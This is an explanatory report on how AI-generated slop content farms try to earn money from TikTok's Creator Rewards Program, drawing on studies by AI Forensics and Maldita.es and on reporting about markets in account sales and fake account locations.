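# AI slop content farms and TikTok's Creator Rewards Program

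## What TikTok pays for and which videos its rules exclude

TikTok, a video app with more than a billion users, pays creators in some countries based on how many views their videos get. Since March 2024 it has done this mainly through the Creator Rewards Program, which covers original videos longer than one minute. Only views from the For You feed count. This feed is the app's main screen, where an algorithm recommends videos, including ones from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

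Some operators try to collect these payments with AI slop, which is low-effort AI-generated material made in bulk to attract attention, regardless of its accuracy or worth. A content farm is a person or group running one or more accounts that mass-produce posts for income. Content farms often post slop, though a farm can operate without AI, and a hobbyist can post slop without trying to make money. TikTok uses the term "AI-generated spam" and says it crowds out original creators, according to TechRadar's *TikTok says AI-generated spam ‘crowds out original creators’*.

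A popular video may be ineligible for payment, and even an eligible one can get many views that earn nothing. A report that an AI video got ten million views is therefore weak evidence of anyone's income unless the reader also knows which account posted it, from where, and how TikTok classified it.

### From a fixed fund to a rate per view

TikTok launched its first payment scheme, the Creator Fund, in July 2020 with $200 million and later raised the sum to $2 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. Creators found the pay very low. Pat Beutow, a sketch comedian who joined in the spring of 2021 and averaged about 2 million views a month, told the magazine he soon realized he would not make a living from it. Soundstripe's *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?*, a vendor's guide, puts the fund's rate at 2 to 4 cents per 1,000 views. At that rate, Beutow would have earned $40 to $80 a month.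 Soundstripe attributes the low pay to TikTok splitting a capped amount among more and more creators.

The Creativity Program Beta followed in 2023, at first by invitation. In *Unlocking even more opportunities for creators with the Creativity Program Beta*, TikTok promised "higher revenue potential" and required videos to be longer than one minute. The Creator Fund had set no minimum length. When announced, the new program ran in the United States, France and Brazil, and Creator Fund members could switch to it. One creator receiving payouts complained to Fortune (2023) that his rates changed for no apparent reason. A TikTok spokesperson replied that rewards depended on "average gross revenue and qualified views".

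On 18 March 2024, TikTok took the scheme out of beta and renamed it the Creator Rewards Program (*Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program*, 2024). It kept the one-minute minimum but changed the payment formula. As evidence of demand for longer videos, TikTok said its users now spent half their time on the app watching videos of more than a minute. According to Soundstripe, the current program pays a rate per 1,000 views instead of a share of a fixed fund, so a creator's earnings need not shrink when others join.

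### From upload to payout

A creator's account must qualify before any of its videos can. In the 2024 announcement, TikTok required creators to be at least 18, have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, and hold a personal account in good standing in a country where the program runs. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) gave the same age, follower and view thresholds in September 2026.

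The country requirement excludes creators in most of the world. In July 2024, TikTok's help page linked to program terms for seven countries: Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Africa was still excluded in October 2026, although its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had pressed TikTok about this. Bannier (2026) observed in *TikTok offers new income route in SA* that a creator there can get millions of views and earn nothing from the program. The country requirement is one reason some operators misstate where an account is based.

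None of these thresholds applies to money from other sources. *How many followers do you need on TikTok to get paid?* (Rodrigue, 2026) lists brand deals and affiliate sales alongside the program. Bannier found that creators in South Africa needed at least 500 followers to let brands turn their existing posts into paid advertisements. An account too small for Creator Rewards may still earn something, but only if a brand chooses it.

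Creators can earn rewards only for videos they post after joining the Creator Rewards Program, so the videos an operator posts to gain the first 10,000 followers earn nothing from it, however well they perform.

Each new video must also be original and longer than a minute. According to TikTok's help page, sponsored videos, Duets (which play beside another user's video) and Stitches (which open with a clip from one) are ineligible. Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program* also lists posts made in Photo Mode, the app's format for still images, as ineligible. An eligible video starts earning rewards once it reaches 1,000 qualified views.

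A qualified view is a view that counts toward payment. TikTok defines it as a unique view from the For You feed and subtracts several kinds:

- views of less than five seconds
- views that the creator or anyone else paid for, including promoted ones
- fraudulent or artificial views
- views from people who marked the video as disliked

Because the views must be unique, a person who replays a video ten times adds at most one view. Views from search results or the creator's profile page do not count, because they do not come from the feed.

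The other factor in the calculation is the RPM, the average amount a creator earns per 1,000 qualified views. In its 2024 announcement, TikTok named four metrics behind the new formula. Originality means quality content unique to the creator, showing a point of view or a creative thought process. Play duration combines watch time with finish rate, roughly how often viewers stay to the end. Search value is higher for videos on topics people are searching for. Audience engagement covers likes, comments and shares. TikTok also rewards an account for its ad value, which depends on how long the account's audience spends watching ads.

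The July 2024 help page gives a slightly different list of RPM factors. It omits originality and adds location, with both the creator's region and the viewer's affecting the rate. TikTok doesn't give weights for the factors in either place. Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok Creator Rewards Program* reports that in 2025 TikTok introduced a further payment, "Additional Rewards", which depends more on depth of engagement than on reach.

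The arithmetic itself is short:

reward = (qualified views ÷ 1,000) × RPM

A creator with 55,000 followers, writing in Passionfruit's *How Much Did A Creator With 55,000 Followers Make In A Week*, found that total views on three eligible videos were 25 to 50 percent higher than qualified views, so between a fifth and a third of the views earned nothing. If the gap is 50 percent, a video with 600,000 total views has 400,000 qualified ones. TikTok's help page gives no standard RPM, so this example uses an illustrative rate of $0.70 per 1,000 qualified views, the middle of the $0.40 to $1.00 range that Soundstripe gives. The reward is then 400 × $0.70, or $280. At the low and high ends of Soundstripe's range, it would be $160 and $400.

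Other guides give higher rates. FluxNote cites $1.30 to $1.90 for American creators who cover technology, which would bring the same video $520 to $760. All these rates come from vendors' guides based on creators' own reports, and people with unusually good or bad results are probably more likely to report them. The rates are good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. The Passionfruit writer's three videos had earned $26.27 in total.

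Estimated rewards appear on the creator's dashboard one to three days after the views. Under the July 2024 rules, TikTok calculated the total the following month and paid on the 15th in Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the United States, if the creator was owed at least $10. Creators in Europe could collect 30 days after the month's end. Before payment, TikTok could still adjust the estimate under its terms.

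### Originality, review and appeal

TikTok's Community Guidelines, which apply to everyone, determine whether a video may stay on the app and whether the algorithm may recommend it. The Creator Rewards Program has its own rules for whether a video can earn money.

The general rules affect payment because only views in the For You feed can count as qualified views. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, lists "unoriginal content" among the categories that TikTok may keep out of that feed. A video kept out of the feed can stay online, and followers can watch it, but it earns nothing from the program.

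The program's rules cover quality as well as copying. According to Tabcut, a vendor's blog, TikTok defines original content as quality work that the creator designed, filmed and produced, and that shows expertise, talent or creativity. After a later update to the program's guidelines, TechIssuesToday's *TikTok creators cry foul as viral videos get disqualified before payday* listed screen recordings, split screens and repetitive slideshows among the low-effort formats that TikTok would not pay for. An operator can make all of these without copying anyone else's footage. The quality rule can therefore exclude videos that would pass a copyright check, and it leaves more to the reviewer's judgment.

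According to TikTok's California filing, automated systems check a video against the Community Guidelines and the feed's standards before it is published. If the video becomes popular, those systems may send it to human moderators to review again. TikTok promises to tell creators when it removes a video and why. Creators can appeal both removals and exclusions from the feed, and human moderators review the appeals.

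TikTok decides separately whether each video is eligible for payment. It shows the decision on the creator's program dashboard, and creators can appeal it too. TikTok can disqualify a video after it has built up views and estimated earnings, and creators have complained about the timing.

### What the rules say about AI-generated videos

TikTok allows AI-generated videos. Its Community Guidelines of September 2025, which it attached to the California filing, required creators to label AI-generated or edited material that realistically depicts people or scenes. They banned AI-generated material that misleads about matters of public importance or harms individuals. An earlier version (TikTok, 2024) accepted a clear caption, watermark or sticker in place of the app's own label. *Community Guidelines* (2026), from the policy tracker toolongdidntread, recorded TikTok's notice that new guidelines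 would replace the 2025 text on 24 September 2026. Rodrigue's *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (2026), written after that date, describes much the same duty, saying that creators may use AI but must label realistic-looking video, images and audio.

Those rules cover posting, but guides for creators contradict each other on whether an AI-generated video can earn money. Storrito, a marketing blog, calls the Creator Rewards Program "off-limits for fully generated work" and describes penalties for unlabeled AI content, ending in permanent removal from the program after a fourth offense. FluxNote says that in 2026, AI-made videos can earn money if the creator labels them and the idea behind them is original.

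Storrito's claim could not be traced to TikTok. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the July 2024 help page on how TikTok calculates rewards has a rule against AI-generated videos. The program's current terms, or a lesson in the Creator Academy (TikTok's in-app courses for creators), may contain one. Until a TikTok page confirms a flat ban, it is best treated as a plausible rumor.

TikTok's originality rule gives reviewers a basis for rejecting AI videos. Storrito says the program's terms exclude content with "minimal original input" and infers that this "effectively disqualifies" fully synthetic videos. That inference goes further than the phrase, which sets a standard of effort. Someone who researches a subject, writes the script and edits generated footage has arguably put in a good deal of effort. The wording that Tabcut reports is stricter about AI, since nobody filmed a generated video,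 but read literally it would also exclude hand-drawn animation. A reviewer could use either phrase to reject a templated AI video, but neither specifies which AI videos qualify.

YouTube's policy is more explicit than TikTok's. Google's list of content that a channel may not earn money from includes AI-generated content that is made with generic templates, seems mass-produced and adds none of the creator's own insight. The policy does not ban AI as such, but its description can fit a content farm's videos.

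### Why the formula can attract mass production

Payment per view favors volume whenever the average video earns more than it costs to make. At the illustrative RPM of $0.70, a video that cost $100 in labor needs about 143,000 qualified views to break even, while one that cost $1 needs about 1,430, not far above the point at which rewards begin. Someone who spends $1 per video doesn't need to know which ones will succeed, because they can post a hundred and make their money from the few that the algorithm promotes. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the July 2024 help page limits how many videos an account can be paid for.

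The one-minute minimum excludes many quick clips, but it is a weaker barrier to AI content farms than to people who film their own videos. Filling a minute with something watchable takes a person with a camera real work, while generated scripts and synthetic voices can fill the extra seconds with little effort. An operator can then build the minimum length into a template. Finish rate probably also gives operators a reason to end videos soon after the minute mark, since viewers are more likely to finish a shorter video.

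Other parts of the program also suit content farms. TikTok recommends its Creator Search Insights tool, which shows creators what people are searching for, and a farm can turn that list into scripts as easily as anyone else. An operator has to meet the account thresholds only once per account, so the more videos an approved account posts, the less effort the thresholds add per video.

TikTok evidently saw some problem with the volume of videos. It wrote in March 2024 that the new formula would reward accounts with clear and engaging content "rather than favoring accounts with an excessive amount of videos". The Blog Herald reads this as an admission that too many videos were competing for the same pool of advertising money, and says TikTok responded by reducing the number of videos allowed to earn from it. Oversupply is a fair guess at TikTok's concern, although TikTok published no figures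 on it and did not mention AI. The claim that TikTok reduced the number of eligible videos fits the announcement less well, because the sentence appeared under play duration, as a remark about watch time and finish rate, and TikTok announced no cap on posting.

TikTok weights pay toward watch time, so videos that people abandon earn a lower rate. This should hurt an account that posts many weak videos, but another video can still be profitable if it costs almost nothing to make. Unless a reviewer judges it unoriginal or low quality, it earns money once it passes 1,000 qualified views, which require viewers to stay past five seconds.

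## How AI videos are made to fit the payout rules

In 2023 and early 2024, a typical AI video made for TikTok's payouts was a narrated slideshow. An operator asked a chatbot for a script, illustrated it with generated still images, had a synthetic voice read it aloud, and stretched the narration past 60 seconds so the video could earn money. In 2025, new models let operators generate video with sound from a written description. The footage was more striking, but it came in clips of a few seconds, and a minute of it cost far more than a minute of slideshow.

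### Scripts, still images and a synthetic voice

Richards (2024) described the slideshow method in *TikTok has an AI conspiracy theory problem*, written for Media Matters, an American media watchdog. She found anonymous accounts telling viewers that the US government had captured vampires, wendigos or King Kong. The voices often came from free text-to-speech programs, and some imitated celebrities such as the podcaster Joe Rogan. The images had the extra fingers and distortions typical of AI art at the time. All the videos were longer than the 60-second minimum.

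The operators swapped advice on Discord, a chat service. One user shared a prompt for a three-part script about a faked moon landing, with a captivating hook, proof and an outro. Another user asked whether an audience aged 30 to 50 was too old to be profitable.

By 1 February 2024, one of these accounts, "forbiddencombo", had received over 342 million views in about a year. A Spanish-language account with the same profile picture, "prohibidocombo", had received over 329 million since September 2023. Richards thought the two were probably connected. If so, posting in Spanish had nearly doubled the operator's views.

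A TikTok spokesperson told AFP for its March 2024 story *‘Creativity Program’: AI conspiracies flood TikTok* that conspiracy theories "are not eligible to earn money or be recommended". AFP also found a YouTube tutorial that advised beginners to make up "something outrageous", such as scientists hiding a saber-toothed tiger. A forbiddencombo video making almost the same claim had 32.3 million views.

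A video probably couldn't get that many views unless the For You feed recommended it. TikTok's systems may have missed such videos, or its moderators may not have counted monster stories as conspiracy theories. Richards thought the stories probably fell outside TikTok's ban on misinformation that causes significant harm. But neither she nor AFP reported payment records, so the views don't show that TikTok paid these accounts.

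Other people made money by supplying the operators. In 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools*, Jason Koebler started from Instagram videos in which influencers claimed to make $10,000 a month with almost no work by putting stolen celebrity clips next to footage of the video game Minecraft. He found thousands of people making videos like these, along with "would you rather" games, scary ocean stories, chatbot-written fun facts and readings of Reddit threads.

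Suppliers sold templates, stock clips, AI voiceover and editing tools, and the services of low-wage video editors in developing countries. Some sold TikTok accounts or help with cashing out. Others sold "metas", strategies for going viral enough to earn money from YouTube or the Creativity Program Beta.

One of the sellers was Musa Mustafa, a former video editor who ran a Discord course called Media Metas. He claimed that his students could earn up to $10,000 a month. Market Realist (2024) called that figure a matter of debate but described Mustafa's own profits as evident.

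The method was easy to follow. PC Gamer's *TikTok is becoming swamped with AI generated conspiracy theory content* described a channel that used several AI tools and a YouTube guru's instructions to make a subtitled video about a scientist who eats Play-Doh, grows taller, loses 60 pounds and cures cancer.

### What text-to-video models changed

A text-to-video model generates moving footage from a written description. Google released a new version of its model, Veo, in Britain in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with Sora 2 that September. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reports that users could now specify fine detail and give characters voices. Operators no longer needed a narrator to connect a series of still pictures. They could produce a fake street interview, a talking animal or a news report about something that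 never happened from a single sentence.

These models are less suited to the one-minute minimum than slideshows, in which a still image can stay on screen for as long as the narrator keeps talking. At Google's August 2026 list prices, a dozen images cost about 40 cents and a minute of synthetic speech about 3 cents. Vendors usually charge for generated footage by the second. In 2025 most models stopped after five to ten seconds, so an operator had to buy several clips and join them to make a video long enough to qualify for payment.

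The slideshow's drawback is that TikTok later ruled out paying for repetitive ones.

### How AI Forensics followed 354 accounts

The most detailed evidence on how these accounts behave comes from a study by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). It covers what the researchers call agentic AI accounts, which use generative AI to automate posting and test which content the algorithm promotes. The researchers inferred the automation from what the accounts posted and how often. They did not observe the operators, and a patient person posting by hand could produce much the same pattern.

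The researchers found the accounts by training a TikTok feed to show them AI videos. They set up a new account in Italy and watched a few dozen AI posts from accounts they knew from an earlier study, AI Forensics' *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality*. Then they scrolled through the For You feed for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025, watching posts that looked AI-generated to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. Finally, they exported the viewing history and removed accounts that did not post AI material.

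The researchers identified 383 accounts and could monitor 354 of them. From 13 August to 13 September 2025, an automated browser visited each profile daily and recorded its videos, views and followers.

The researchers acknowledge that their method narrowed the sample, because TikTok's algorithm adapts quickly and watching one kind of video brought more of the same. The sample contains many accounts devoted to sexualized images of women, and a fifth of the accounts were in Italian. Some videos were also inaccessible on some days.

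The sample probably overstates how well AI accounts do in general, because the researchers could only find accounts that TikTok's feed was already recommending.

Even in this sample, 123 accounts posted nothing during the month, while 205 posted something new and 26 ended with fewer posts than they started with. The active accounts averaged about one new post a day. Eleven posted more than 100 videos in the month, and the busiest posted 374, or about a dozen a day. The most any account posted in a single day was 70.

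About two-thirds of the accounts stuck to one format and subject with slight variations, often reusing the same prompt or a lightly edited one. Only 18 accounts mainly used the older style of AI-narrated stories over a mix of generated and stock images.

Posting more did not reliably bring more views. None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten most viewed, and the correlation between new posts and views was weak (r = 0.20). One account posted 104 videos that averaged 774 views, while the most viewed account got 98 million views in the month with videos of animals and sports. New posts were more closely correlated with new followers (r = 0.57), which matters to an operator trying to reach 10,000 followers.

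### Where the 4.5 billion views came from

Press coverage of the study focused on its largest number, 4.5 billion views, and often presented it as one month's total. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the figure as "4.5 billion views in one month".

The 4.5 billion views appear to be cumulative. Stanusch and colleagues report in their results that the 354 accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts in all, 9,898 of them from the month of monitoring. The confusion about the period probably began with AI Forensics itself. In their summary, the researchers date all 43,798 posts to that month, and AI Forensics' project page, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), puts the view count directly below a sentence about analyzing the accounts "over one month".

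The figures for individual accounts also make a monthly total of 4.5 billion views very unlikely. The ten most viewed accounts together got about 346 million views that month. To make up the rest, the other 344 accounts, more than a third of which posted nothing new, would have needed to average 12 million each, almost as many as the tenth-ranked account's 14 million.

### How many posts could earn money

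Kapwing, a video-editing company, found that 59 percent of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts were AI slop (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). In that percentage, a six-second clip, which is too short to earn a payout, counts the same as a video that qualifies.

Stanusch and colleagues checked the 354 accounts they monitored against the Creator Rewards Program's main thresholds. When the monitoring began, 129 had enough followers. Of these, 89 also had enough views over 30 days, and 62 of the 89 had posted at least one video longer than a minute. So only about one in six accounts had posted a video that might have earned money.

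The researchers counted only 13 percent of all posts as eligible. In their summary, however, they give 13 percent as the share of posts by the 129 accounts with enough followers. If the summary is correct, the share of all posts would be lower.

Both numbers are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of who got paid. The researchers could not see whether an account had joined the program or whether a reviewer had rejected its videos as unoriginal. They also did not report checking the country requirement, and Italy was not on TikTok's July 2024 list of eligible countries. However, some accounts may have passed 10,000 followers after the count.

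The vast majority of posts were too short to qualify because they lasted five to eight seconds, the standard length of a clip from a video model in 2025. To make a video longer than a minute, an operator needed a story made of at least six clips, with characters and settings that stayed recognizable from one to the next.

Video tools often return several versions of a clip for the same prompt so that the user can choose the best one. Some operators used all the versions in a single video to make it longer. In one example, children fall into a hole, cement buries them, and a cat comes to rescue them. The plot takes 35 seconds, then repeats in a different rendering, which brings the video to 70 seconds.

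Adding spare versions of the same story to a video meets the minimum length at little or no extra cost, since the operator has already paid for them. It probably lowers the finish rate, because many viewers will leave when the story starts over. A reviewer could also reject the video as low-effort.

### What a payable minute costs

The break-even point follows from the price of footage and the RPM:

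qualified views needed = (price per second × 60 ÷ RPM) × 1,000

In 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that AI video generation prices ranged from $0.08 a second for an Alibaba model to $0.40 a second for Google's Veo 3. A minute of footage therefore cost between $4.80 and $24. At an illustrative RPM (revenue per 1,000 qualified views) of $1, a one-minute video needed between 4,800 and 24,000 qualified views to cover that cost. At an RPM of $0.40, the bottom of Soundstripe's range, it needed between 12,000 and 60,000.

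By late 2026 the cheapest footage cost less, but the price of the most expensive Google model in the study had not changed. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026), a vendor's comparison of official rates, lists the lowest price as $0.02 a second for P-Video, a model that trades image quality for speed. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced Google's November release of that model at a 30 percent lower price. The table below uses prices for 1080p, the resolution that Stanusch and colleagues list as a program requirement. Its per-second rate for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash comes from *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) by TrustList, a software directory.

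| Model | Price per second | Cost of one minute | Qualified views needed at a $1 RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Video | $0.04 | $2.40 | 2,400 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.08 | $4.80 | 4,800 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.104 | $6.24 | 6,240 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.12 | $7.20 | 7,200 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $24.00 | 24,000 |

Longer clips may matter as much as lower prices. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generates up to 15 seconds at a time, so an operator can fill a minute with four clips instead of the eight needed with an eight-second model. According to TrustList, a user can also extend a clip in steps to 30 seconds. With fewer clips to join, an operator has less need to repeat a plot.

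Of the ten busiest accounts in the AI Forensics study, five averaged fewer than 2,500 views per post, which would barely cover the cost of the cheapest minute in the table even if every view qualified. Three averaged more than 32,000, enough to cover the most expensive minute if about three-quarters of the views qualified. Several of these accounts mainly posted very short clips, so this comparison only shows what their audiences might have been worth.

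The sum leaves out several costs. An operator may need a few attempts to get a usable clip, so invideo suggests multiplying the official rate by the number of attempts. Some vendors, though, don't charge for failed generations. Editing and posting also take time, and the videos that earn money have to cover the cost of those that don't.

If each usable clip takes three attempts, a minute of video that would have cost $4.80 costs $14.40. If only one video in four earns anything, each successful one has to bring in $57.60 to cover the cost of all four, which takes 57,600 qualified views at a $1 RPM. The number of attempts and the success rate are invented for this example, but neither seems extreme.

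Some operators pay less than the table suggests. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI let people generate videos for free in their apps to attract users. Operators can also mix a few seconds of generated footage with still images and narration, which brings the cost closer to that of a slideshow.

Stanusch and colleagues estimated that the 10,289 videos in their study whose length matched a model's standard output cost $8,100 to $25,800 to make in total, or roughly $0.80 to $2.50 each. The estimated total per account ranged from $1 to $1,237. At these prices, an operator can afford to post many clips that the program will never pay for, provided they lead to income elsewhere.

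### Income from outside the program

Operators can sell things without making minute-long videos. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) found that some sell the account itself once it has enough followers. Others advertise products to their audience.

Stanusch and colleagues found 12 accounts that uploaded sponsored posts or advertisements, usually after they had built a following. Some imitated human influencers by showing the same AI-generated character in every post and writing captions in the first person. They did not always disclose their paid partnerships.

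Two of the 12 accounts sold health supplements. One had started with images of women, switched to health advice, and then begun advertising real products. The other had posted AI-generated health advice before switching to non-AI advertisements. Views fell steeply on both accounts after they started selling. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok had limited the posts or viewers had lost interest.

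Two more accounts promoted only their own merchandise, in one case with AI imitations of celebrities.

TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store, lets creators earn a commission on other sellers' goods, usually up to 20 percent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that had posted racist AI videos and also had active shop listings. The most popular video it found, with nearly 4 million views, mocked South Asian migrants in a small boat. Its creator's shop sold energy drinks, creatine and air fryer liners.

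TikTok told the Bureau that three of the accounts had made sales through their listings. It gave no amounts, and there is no evidence that the other eight earned any commission. The Bureau also found that CapCut, a video editor owned by TikTok's parent company, had paid some operators for popular editing templates.

Selling to would-be operators seems to be more common than sponsorship. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 accounts whose profiles advertised AI tools, websites or courses on making viral videos, about three times as many as posted sponsored content. The coaches that Richards described in 2024 sold weekly calls, video ideas and expensive memberships, and earned commissions by recommending AI services, so they could profit even if their students' videos earned nothing. Gurus in Brazil use the name "TikTok Dark" when they teach people to run faceless, AI-heavy accounts, according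 to Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts*.

These accounts advertise tools such as Yapper.so, which offers a catalog of video ideas with ready-made prompts and sends the prompts directly to a video model. This saves users from paying to test prompts of their own that fail. An account known for fake news reports, with more than half a million followers, linked to the site from its profile.

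Yapper's home page featured customer reviews praising the income its videos had brought in. Stanusch and colleagues looked up three of the reviewers, who all appeared to run AI accounts on Instagram. Two advertised Yapper in their profiles, and the third advertised a rival tool and a gambling site.

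## How accounts are grown, relocated and sold

A TikTok account in the Creator Rewards Program is worth money because it already has the 10,000 followers the program requires and TikTok already treats it as belonging to an eligible country. The account's country also affects its RPM. Some people therefore grow accounts to sell, and others make an account run from one country look as if it belongs to another.

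### Growing an audience with invented protests

Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking nonprofit, published the most detailed investigation of this business in January 2026. Its researchers came across AI-generated videos of protests in Spain while working on a different story. They told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok*, that they then found accounts with similar names showing protests in Italy, Germany and Britain.

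For *TikTok polarization industry*, Maldita.es collected 550 accounts in about two months. The accounts had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of supposed protests in 18 countries. The videos had more than 89 million views in total, or about 15,000 each on average, though some reached 4 million.

The researchers did not try to find every account of this kind, and they left out related material, such as AI videos of impossible amounts of snow in Russia. The protest videos were fairly easy to recognize as AI-generated. Many still had the watermark of the tool that made them, and TikTok had labeled some as AI-generated. In others, someone had blurred the watermark, or a protester's arm passed through another person.

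The operators picked countries that were in the news. They posted videos of Venezuelans weeping with joy, Iranians demanding freedom and pro-Palestinian marchers in London, and urged viewers to comment, share and follow. Some accounts had posted babies, kittens or tarot readings before posting political videos. On one account that posted both, videos of protests in Venezuela got more views than videos of babies. Maldita.es found that another account reached 10,000 followers in nine days.

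There is good evidence that these operators wanted money. During Chile's 2025 presidential election, one account posted videos supporting both candidates within hours of each other, which someone who cared about the result would be unlikely to do. Other accounts' profiles included requests for help reaching 10,000 followers or offers to sell American and British accounts. Similar usernames, shared profile pictures and identical creation dates suggested that some operators ran several accounts.

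One operator explained the business to the researchers. Maldita.es reported that he managed at least three of the accounts, while one of the researchers told Hendrix it was around six. He used emotional videos about current events to gain followers, and said a strong trend could bring 50,000 in three or four days. After that, an operator could join the Creator Rewards Program or sell the account.

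He said a person could earn "roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month" from the program, depending on how much they worked. He had a reason to exaggerate, since he hoped the researchers would work with him, and Maldita.es published no payment records to support his claim.

The claim is possible but looks high for a typical operator. At the illustrative RPM of $0.70, earning $1,000 takes about 1.4 million qualified views. Someone whose videos averaged as many views as those in Maldita.es' sample would need to post more than 90 videos a month, all longer than a minute, even if every view qualified. At the same rate, all 89 million views in the sample would have been worth about $62,000, or $113 per account, and many of those views could not have earned anything.

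More than 60 of the 550 accounts had passed 10,000 followers, and several had recently begun posting AI videos longer than a minute. Sellers told the researchers that their accounts were already earning money. Maldita.es concluded from this that TikTok "is directly funding this content". The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that some accounts were meeting the program's requirements and that their operators said TikTok paid.

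Carlos Hernández-Echevarría, associate director of Maldita.es, complained to Hendrix that researchers have to rely on assumptions and on what operators tell them. He argued that TikTok could reveal whether an account is in the program without disclosing what it earns.

Maldita.es did not quote a reply from TikTok. When Hendrix asked in February 2026 whether TikTok, regulators or other researchers had responded, Hernández-Echevarría said regulators and researchers had shown interest but did not mention TikTok.

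Some TikTok users raise the numbers on one another's posts so that their accounts can qualify for payment. Karhawi and Araujo, in *BORA MONETIZAR!*, studied 123 TikTok videos about these exchanges and found loose cooperation based on returning favors, with no central organizer. An account can therefore reach the threshold even if few people want to watch it.

### False account regions

By January 2026, Maldita.es listed Mexico and the seven countries on TikTok's July 2024 list as the places where the program ran. Operators elsewhere can be paid only if TikTok believes they are in one of those eight countries. The operator who spoke to Maldita.es said people in excluded countries could get around the rule by disguising an account's location.

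Brazilian operators can join the program honestly because Brazil is on the list, but they have a reason to pose as foreign, since accounts in richer countries earn more. In August 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, reported that the "TikTok Dark" gurus encouraged Brazilians to pass their accounts off as American, British or German.

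American accounts sold at a premium in WhatsApp groups. The same groups sold the identification and tax documents needed to withdraw the earnings. An operator without suitable documents could see rewards on a popular account's dashboard but be unable to collect them.

The trade in documents is better evidence that TikTok pays these accounts than follower counts are. An account can get views without American tax papers, so the people buying them presumably expect TikTok to pay. But the trade can't show how much TikTok pays these accounts, or how often it catches them before paying. It is unclear whether TikTok acted against the gurus or the sellers.

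A Brazilian who runs an account registered in the United States has good reason to make videos for Americans, because the viewer's location also affects the pay rate. Indicator and Lupa concluded that the difference in pay gave operators a further incentive to put AI slop and misinformation into American feeds. That incentive could explain why someone with no stake in American politics would make videos about it.

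Germany also attracts foreign operators. In July 2026, Indicator found dozens of accounts run from outside the country that had reached millions of people with potentially illegal videos. Indicator's one-line summary doesn't include the videos' subjects, any payments or a response from TikTok.

### What an account costs

Alexios Mantzarlis, one of Indicator's founders, came across the Brazilian market while investigating fake newscasts in Spanish. His article *Dozens of TikTok accounts use AI avatars of real journalists* (2025) describes a video in which an AI copy of the news anchor Enrique Acevedo falsely claimed that a secret American law allows the government to abduct children.

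One account posted the video nineteen times, changing the date each time so that the law always seemed about to take effect. One of these posts got 3.7 million views. Indicator counted 94 accounts, with 1.7 million followers in total, that used AI copies of real journalists, and reported that TikTok had banned all 94. The investigation led Mantzarlis to a WhatsApp group where people traded accounts that were supposedly already earning money.

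In *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, Mantzarlis (2026) later counted more than 2,000 accounts offered for sale in one such group in the five months to 27 January 2026, at prices from 95 cents to $235. Most were in Brazil or the United States, and others were in Egypt, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Some had built their followings with posts about health, news, politics or religion.

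Most sellers claimed that an account was ready to earn from the Creator Rewards Program or TikTok Shop. Mantzarlis could not verify how many accounts anyone bought. Egypt and Italy were not on Maldita.es' list of eligible countries, so accounts there could not have earned from the program unless someone moved them to an eligible country. A buyer might still want one for its audience or for TikTok Shop. TikTok's terms forbid buying and selling accounts.

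At an RPM of $0.70, a buyer would need about 336,000 qualified views to recover the $235 price of the most expensive account in the group. One successful video can bring in that many, which helps explain why people would pay. The price is also low compared with the income that Maldita.es' source described. An owner would have little reason to sell an account for $235 if it reliably earned $1,000 a month.

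The prices may be low because the income depends more on the operator's work than on the account. In that case, the buyer is mainly saving the time it takes to gain followers, which isn't much if a good news trend can bring in 50,000 within days. Buyers may also expect TikTok to ban the account, or doubt that the seller is honest about it.

Besides WhatsApp, accounts are sold on FameSwap, a website where people trade social media profiles and those with more followers sell for more. Maldita.es found accounts filled with AI tarot videos there.

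### Political falsehoods before and after the new video models

Operators were using political falsehoods to attract views well before they could generate realistic videos of protests. In July 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified 41 TikTok accounts that it called "AI content farms". They had posted 9,784 videos with AI voiceovers since March 2023 and received more than 380 million views, Net Influencer reported. Their false stories included one about Donald Trump being arrested for attacking Maine's secretary of state.

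TikTok had removed 14 of the 41 accounts before NewsGuard contacted it and took down eight more afterward, which left 19 active on 10 July. A spokesperson said TikTok would keep removing content that broke its rules. NewsGuard's term refers to how the accounts made their videos, not to whether TikTok paid for them.

A Wall Street Journal investigation published in August 2024, during the American presidential campaign, traced thousands of videos with political lies and exaggerations to 91 accounts in China, Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies* (2024). Graphika, a firm that analyzes online networks, contributed to the investigation. Its *Election 2024* (2024) describes AI-made videos attacking Trump as prominent among those found.

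The Washington Free Beacon (2024), a conservative news site, reported the Journal's finding that TikTok had recommended the accounts' videos more than 108 million times. One video falsely claimed that a gunman had opened fire at a Trump event in March. Another claimed that Melania Trump had filed for divorce.

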